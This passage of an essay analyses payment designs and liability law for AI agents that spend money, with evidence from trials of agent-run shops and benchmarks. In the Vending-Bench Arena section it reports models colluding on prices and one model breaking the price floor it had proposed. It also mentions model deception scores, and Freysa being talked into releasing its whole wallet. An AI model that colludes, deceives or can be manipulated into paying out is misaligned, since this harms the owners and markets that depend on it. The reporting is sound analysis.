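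Another standard, ERC-7710, lets a smart-contract wallet delegate payments under conditions that can restrict recipients as well as amounts. x402 supports it, but according to the specification, an owner can cancel the delegation after the facilitator has tested the payment and before it goes through. In Coinbase's version of the payment process, the seller does the work between those two steps. If the owner cancels then, the seller of the carton report could refuse to deliver it but would already have paid to produce it.

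### Where each limit sits

| Design | What the agent has | Who enforces the limit | Type of limit | How the owner stops it | What a thief can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid account | Separate sum | Account provider | Cumulative, set by the balance | Disconnect the agent or withdraw the money | The balance and any automatic top-ups |
| Virtual card on a credit line | Restricted key | Card issuer | Per payment, cumulative or both | Cancel the number | Whatever the limits still allow |
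| Stripe's shared token | Restricted key | Stripe | Cumulative, for one seller | Have the platform revoke the token | Little with the token, but possibly every stored card with the platform's credentials |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Restricted key | The user, through her approval | Per purchase | Refuse the request | Little, if she reads each request |
| x402 wallet | Separate sum | The blockchain for the balance, the agent's software for lower limits | Balance, plus optional limits of both types | Move the money | The whole balance |
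| Coinbase spend permission | Restricted key | A program on the blockchain | Cumulative, for each period | Revoke it on the blockchain | The allowance, in every period until it ends |

A cautious owner can combine these designs. The food company might keep $500 in an x402 wallet and give its agent permission to spend up to $100 a week from it. A thief would then need several weeks to take everything.

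### Which design is most like a peculium?

The prepaid account and the funded x402 wallet are the closest to the peculium. In both, the principal sets aside real assets that it still owns, as a Roman master had to, and lets the agent pay from them. The agent is similar to a slave whose fund came with free administration, the power to dispose of its assets. The principal can also take the money back, as the master could.

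The other designs resemble different parts of the Roman scheme. A user who approves a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet acts much like a master who ordered a particular deal. A virtual card, a Visa token or a spend permission is more like the limited appointment of a manager. It lets the agent use the principal's general assets for certain purposes, but the principal has set aside no separate fund.

Like the $10,000 wallet in the carton example, the prepaid account and the x402 wallet still have neither a liability cap nor a ring-fence. The Roman fund capped liability but may not have been ring-fenced.

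Card tokens and spend permissions also lack both, and they have no separate fund for a ring-fence to protect. A law that limited suppliers' claims to "the agent's fund" would have to define that fund, which could be the $300 the agent was allowed to spend this week, the $30 it had left, or the whole account behind the permission.

None of the designs includes the praetor's rule on bad-faith withdrawals, so a solvent company may empty its agent's wallet whenever it likes. For small purchases, x402's batch payments offer a technical substitute for the rule. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request. Payment channels of this kind usually give the seller time to redeem the vouchers before the buyer can withdraw the deposit.

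One advantage of the x402 wallet over a slave's fund is that anyone who knows its address can look up the balance on the blockchain. A printer could check that the wallet held $10,000 before accepting an order. But the printer could not see how many other suppliers were counting on the same money, or stop the food company from moving it before the bill came due.

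## What agents have done with money under their control

A wallet's balance limits what an agent can pay out, but the food company's agent ordered $60,000 worth of cartons without paying anything. Since 2025, companies have put agents in charge of shops, bank accounts and bargaining budgets, which has produced some evidence of how agents lose money. The important questions about each trial are whether the loss stayed within the fund, whether the agent promised more than the fund could cover, and whether the people it dealt with talked it into bad terms.

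### An office shop in 2025

Anthropic let one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and took requests from staff. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, built the equipment and kept the fridge stocked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, when staff talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. According to Anthropic's report at the time, that phase lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

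Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This was only a rule of the experiment and did not cap what suppliers could claim.

The second phase used Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to ordinary procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius could also now collect a customer's money before ordering. But it still could not pay suppliers itself and had to check with a person before each purchase, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a balance alone would have protected the shop.

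Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A spending limit that blocks payments would not stop the shop from issuing store credits, because they are promises of future goods. Both agents ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, shared many of the same blind spots, which made one agent's approval a weak safeguard against the other's mistakes.

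The agents came closest to taking on an open-ended debt through a contract for onions. A staff member asked to fix the price of a large January purchase in advance, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the customer the difference, with no maximum. At $1.65 a pound, it would have owed $400. Neither agent objected. Seymour cancelled the plan after another staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. As with the cartons, a spending limit would not have prevented the agents from making the promise.

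In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar shop in their newsroom. The agent had $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters also persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Slashdot says the machine went bankrupt but puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, which suggests the loss stayed within the $1,000 fund. A limit on payments doesn't protect stock, though, because an agent can spend $600 on snacks within its limit and then give them all away.

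### A store with $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. The founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to RetailOwner's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. Slashdot quotes Business Insider as calling it a corporate credit card. A debit card normally stops working when the account is empty, whereas a credit card lets the agent run up a debt.

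By September, $60,000 was left, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Some of the other $40,000 presumably went on decorating and unsold stock, so not all of it was lost. In April, Luna had told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

Luna, an AI agent running a San Francisco store, made most of the reported mistakes itself, with no sign that a supplier had tricked it. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that it muddled the work schedule so badly that the store closed for three days. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, which the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*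 (2026) attributes to system errors.

The $100,000 fund did not cap what the experiment could cost the founders, because they had signed the lease and would presumably still owe rent if the money ran out.

The balance could also overstate what belonged to the store. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from its thirteenth day of trading, mentions consignment deals. Under a typical consignment deal, an artist owns a picture until the store sells it, and the store then owes the artist most of the price. If a picture sells for $200 and the artist's share is $120, the account grows by $200 but the store keeps only $80.

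Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A spending limit high enough for a café's normal supplies would have allowed both purchases. The café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before Andon Labs switched to a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Mona accepted a loss on one event to get publicity.

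### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs also uses a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, because nobody can rerun a real shop's year with a different model. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change their offers. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

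In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 on the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, Futurism reported. By late July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. That is about 18 per cent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, as cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

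These scores show that agents can now protect and grow a small fund, even when some suppliers are dishonest. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because Opus 5's average could also come from four runs ending at about $13,977 and one ending at zero. The simulation is also a poor test of debts like the carton order. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, which summarises the rules, mentions only one debt, the machine's $2 daily fee, and an agent goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees, or $20.

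Models that score higher have not always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier models but made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) judged Claude Fable 5 a step back towards those earlier models.

In the Arena version of the test, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same busy street. They were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed. Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for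 Opus 5 and $3,200 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had accepted terms that let their rival undercut them, so they could lose sales without making a bad payment. In a real market, the agreement might also expose the owners of all three agents to antitrust claims, regardless of how much money the agents had left.

### Bargains within the budget

An agent can also stay within its budget and still overpay. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each one's Claude agent $100 to spend. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week in December 2025, the agents bargained with each other without needing anyone's approval, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic settled the balances afterwards with gift cards, so the sellers, all colleagues, did not have to worry about being paid.

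Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus paid $2.45 less on average than Haiku for the same item, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so the people who did worse generally didn't notice, and a $100 limit would not have alerted them.

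Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books instead of spending money, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. It attributed most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited knowledge of their owners.

Agents may be treated less fairly by strangers than by colleagues. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned them and paid. All the models it tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Some also sent money to manipulative sellers, although Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. The money was simulated, and newer models may do better.

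A fair test of bargaining has to separate a poor deal that is still worth accepting from one the agent should have refused. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for supply contracts by comparing agents with a game-theoretic equilibrium, which is roughly what fully rational bargainers would do given what each of them knows. If cartons are worth $10,000 to a buyer and cost the printer $6,000, an agent that pays $9,500 gives the printer most of the gain, while one that pays $11,000 leaves its principal worse off than with no deal, even though a $12,000 limit could allow both payments.

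### Two wallets that paid out

In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a cryptocurrency wallet, told it never to release the money, and invited the public to try to persuade it to do so. Each attempt cost a fee, most of which went into the wallet. On the 482nd attempt, a participant succeeded, and Freysa sent away the whole balance, about $47,000. The limit on Freysa's spending was an instruction to the model. A payment limit in separate software could have kept most of the money in the wallet, but it would have defeated the purpose of the contest.

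In the second case, a theft in March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The failure was in controlling who could give the agent orders. No spending cap blocked the payment, and the developers could not simply reverse it.

### How much the balance protected

| Trial | Did the loss stay within the fund? | Did the agent make promises beyond it? | Did others talk it into bad terms? |
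|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, 2025 | Apparently | Nearly, with the onions | Yes, often |
| Wall Street Journal machine, 2025 | Probably | None reported | Yes |
| Andon Market, 2026 | Yes for the cash, by September | None reported, but its founders signed a lease | None reported |
| Vending-Bench Arena, 2026 | Yes, all three agents made money | None reported | Yes, on the price floor |
| Project Deal, December 2025 | Yes | None reported | Weaker models got worse prices |
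| Freysa, 2024 | Yes, but it lost everything | No | Yes |

The first column is encouraging, mostly because an agent cannot pay out money it doesn't have. A small prepaid balance therefore protects well against theft and foolish purchases. But the more common losses in these trials came from poor prices, unwanted stock and giveaways, which a spending limit does little to prevent.

The second column is much weaker evidence. These agents rarely had a chance to borrow or buy on credit from a stranger. People checked Claudius's purchases, and by August 2025 Andon Labs was offering to help the agents on its seven office machines with their orders, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The onion contract shows that an agent could make an open-ended promise when asked. No trial tested whether a supplier could then collect from the agent's owner.

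Most of the customers were also colleagues or journalists, who enjoyed tricking the agents but had little to gain from ruining them. A professional fraudster would try harder for a $100,000 account than for a free PlayStation. But the models are improving quickly, and a newer one might avoid mistakes such as ordering eggs for a café without a stove. Owners may respond by trusting agents with more money. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a system that lets other people hand over a business to agents that can use the business's email, phone and bank account.

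The trials are also too small to rule out rare but expensive mistakes. Even if none of Project Deal's 186 deals had gone seriously wrong, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming the deals were independent). At that rate, an agent placing 1,000 orders a year would make 16 serious mistakes on average, and some of those orders might be on credit.

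## Purchases that were authorised but wrong

A purchase is authorised but wrong when the payment stays within the user's limits and the merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the user didn't want it. Luna made this kind of bad choice when it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers. They cost far less than the store's $100,000, and no report suggests that the supplier sent the wrong goods. The rules on payment disputes offer little help, because they mostly cover theft and sellers who fail to deliver.

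Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives the example of an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent picks the wrong weekend, buys flights that the airline won't refund, and chooses a hotel that is a 40-minute journey from the beach. It also agrees when the airline's agent proposes a revised deal without checked bags. Wagman calls this "authorized, delivered, and wrong". Suppose the flights cost $1,900 and the hotel $2,700, and the parents ask their bank for the money back.

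### Credit cards and debit cards in the United States

The federal rule *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes with official comments, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. According to one comment, a cardholder who lends her card to a relative or colleague owes the full amount even if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she had already told the card issuer that the person could no longer use the card. The parents asked their agent to book a holiday, so they would probably owe the $1,900 even though it chose the wrong weekend.

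Debit cards and bank transfers come under Regulation E. Under its test, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorised if another person started it without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. Apparent authority alone does not count against her, which looks more generous, but the test excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card or login. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, she is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she notifies the bank. She would remain liable until then even if she had told the agent to stop.

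The exception refers to a "person", so it is unclear how it applies to software. An older text of the regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The parents could argue that their agent is neither. But the main test also requires a person other than the consumer to have started the transfer, so if the agent is not a person, the payment might count as the parents' own. The bank could also argue that the relevant person is the company that provides the agent, and that the parents gave that company their login.

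The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that a consumer would also have to show that she received no benefit, which would be difficult for a family that took the flights.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* if they did not accept the goods or services, or if the seller did not deliver them as agreed, for example by sending the wrong quantity, delivering late or delivering to the wrong place. The consumer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge, and need not pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The parents would struggle to use this rule because their agent agreed to the wrong weekend. The airline is offering the flights it sold, and the hotel never claimed to be closer to the beach.

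A cardholder can also raise against the issuer most claims she has against the merchant. The purchase must usually have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. This right doesn't help the parents either, because they have no claim against the airline.

The table gives the usual result for a consumer under the federal rules.

| What happens | Credit card | Debit card |
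|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen card | She owes at most $50 | She owes at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and possibly more later |
| Her agent books the wrong weekend | She owes the full price | She owes the full price |
| Her agent buys something after she has told the bank to stop it | She owes nothing, if she gets no benefit | She usually owes nothing, if she gets no benefit |
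| The hotel takes her money and has no room for her | She can dispute the charge | She has no equivalent right against the bank |

*Disputed Territory* (2020), by the credit union association NAFCU, describes the difference reflected in the last row. The card networks have voluntarily added protections beyond the federal minimum, so a debit card user may still get her money back.

Businesses have weaker protection. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a bank and a business customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by an order that nobody authorised. The food company would therefore be very unlikely to get its bank to cover an order that its agent was allowed to place.

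#### Banks rewrite their terms

Several American banks have changed their contracts to make customers responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts. In November, 송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank's revised terms treat everything such an agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's were due to start on 24 November.

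For a purchase like the holiday, these terms add little to the federal rules, but they matter more after a hack. The statute behind Regulation E bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights, so a bank probably cannot use its terms to charge her for a transfer the law counts as unauthorised. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

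Banks cite uncertainty about liability as one reason for keeping outside agents away from customers' money, but they also have a commercial reason. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. If the three banks had to pay 3 per cent interest to stop agents moving this money to better accounts, it would cost them $47 billion a year.

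### Europe and Britain

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, though she can consent in advance to a series of payments. Her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment. It can leave her to bear up to €50 in the EU, or £35 in the UK, if someone used a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. American law expressly makes a customer fully liable when someone she trusted exceeds the authority she gave, but European law has no such express rule. A European customer whose agent spent €125 against a €120 limit would therefore have a better argument for a refund than an American would, although her bank might reply that sharing her login was grossly negligent.

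The parents would still lose, because they consented to payments for a holiday within their budget. European law lets a payer ask for a refund of an authorised payment within eight weeks if the merchant initiated the charge, she agreed to it without knowing the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule covers unexpectedly high charges, so it would not apply just because the hotel was badly chosen.

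The right to cancel is more useful. A consumer who buys goods online in the EU or the UK can usually return them within 14 days without giving a reason, so an agent's mistake may cost her little more than the postage. But this right does not cover flights, or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

For items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, British credit card users can also claim against the card company if the supplier breaks its contract or misrepresents what it is selling. The parents could use this if the hotel had falsely advertised a beachfront location, but not if their agent had ignored an accurate map.

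### A valid signature on a bad choice

A signed mandate would make the parents' dispute easier to investigate but probably harder to win. It could prove that they allowed hotel bookings of up to $3,000 and that this one cost $2,700. Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood their preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives.

Records can be inadequate even when the instruction was clear. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's provider can show the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

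An agent can buy something against the user's instructions because the user may have given it general permission to check out weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid permission, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the user approves and other companies can check. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would require agents to keep records of their actions for users, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the three companies involved.

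Better records would settle the shirt dispute but not every dispute about a holiday. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all the user's stated requirements, but the connection leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she had obviously wanted a ticket she could use. No signed record would contain that condition, because she hadn't thought to state it.

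Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and reasons to stop and ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Software can easily check that instruction, and it would have saved the parents $1,900 if the airline's system had labelled the fare correctly. A preference for a relaxing holiday is harder to check, and listing every preference in advance could take the user as much effort as booking the trip herself.

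### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

Wagman suggests settling in advance who pays, for example by placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The precedent is from October 2015, when the major card networks changed who paid for losses from counterfeit cards used in most American shops. Banks had usually borne these losses. After the change, the shop's side paid if a thief copied a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that could not read chips. The bank still paid if it had never issued a chip card. Each side could therefore avoid the loss by upgrading.

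The same principle gives different answers for different parts of the holiday.

| What went wrong | Who could most cheaply have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The flights did not match the dates the parents gave | Agent provider | Compare the dates before paying |
| The parents wanted to walk to the beach but never said so | The parents, or the provider if the need was obvious | Say so, or ask |
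| The airline's agent removed the checked bags | Airline | Show the change as clearly as the price |
| A booking platform put the hotel first because the hotel had paid it | Platform | Disclose the payment or ignore it in the ranking |

The case for holding the agent provider liable is strongest when the agent books the wrong dates. Suppose an agent books 1,000 holidays a year and gets the weekend wrong for 20 of them, at a cost of $1,900 each, or $38,000 in total. If every family spent $4 worth of time checking the dates, the checks would cost $4,000. If the provider could add an automatic check for $2,000 a year, it should pay for the mistakes, because that would give it a reason to add the check.

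A hotel that supplied the room that was booked usually could not have prevented the mistake, because it did not know what the parents wanted. Merchants may still bear many of these losses. Goodwin expects some buyers who merely regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem, and when a card issuer credits the customer, the merchant generally absorbs the cost. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's provider, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power, so who pays would depend more on the merchant's size than on who could have avoided the mistake.

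The platform may also be the agent's provider. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but that a provider paid by merchants would have a conflict of interest users could not see. The proposed remedy is a duty of loyalty modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, with disclosure of paid influence and independent checks.

The payment firm is poorly placed to prevent any of the four mistakes, since it may see only a merchant's name and an amount. It could ask the parents to confirm every payment, but that would delay the good purchases too. A payment firm might still choose to cover such losses, as an insurer would, to attract customers. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that American Express pledged in April 2026 to pay when agents go wrong.

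The chip rule was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a terminal read chips. It is harder to check whether an agent chose a good hotel, so a closer equivalent would cover specific limits. If the parents had forbidden nonrefundable fares, for example, the provider would pay when its agent failed to pass the limit on, and the airline would pay when it received the limit but sold the fare anyway.

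Wagman doubts that private standards can settle liability, because every company involved would prefer someone else to pay. The chip liability shift counts against that view, since the card networks imposed it themselves. They could because banks and shops needed access to the networks, and agent providers increasingly need it too. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. But following these rules does not protect a provider from a customer's claim that its agent exceeded her instructions.

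### The New York attorney's proposal

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on these disputes at its annual conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. They also worried that a shopping task could give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase required. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

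The proposal suits the shirt and flight-date cases, where the provider had the instruction and could have checked the agent's choice against it. It would fill a gap, because Goodwin finds that current payment law does not settle disputes between a user and an agent's provider. General legal principles apply instead, and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

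Vague instructions are the main difficulty. Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News. If he had set no maximum price, the agent arguably did what he asked. But the fee was an obvious reason to check with him first, which would have taken one message. A court could hold the provider to the standard of a competent human assistant, who would have asked about the fee but might not have guessed, for example, how far a family was willing to walk to the beach.

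Providers could also face claims from users who have merely changed their minds. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If one user in a hundred genuinely loses $1,900 each year, refunds average $19 per user, which the provider can afford. If users who changed their minds raise the number of such claims to one in ten, refunds average $190 per user and take most of the revenue.

A provider in that position would probably ask users to approve more purchases. Goodwin thinks having users review the terms before each purchase would reduce disputes more effectively, but would make the product less attractive. If the provider's terms capped its liability at a year's fees, as software suppliers' terms usually do, it would owe the parents at most $240 of the $1,900, so the attorney's rule would need a law that overrides such caps.
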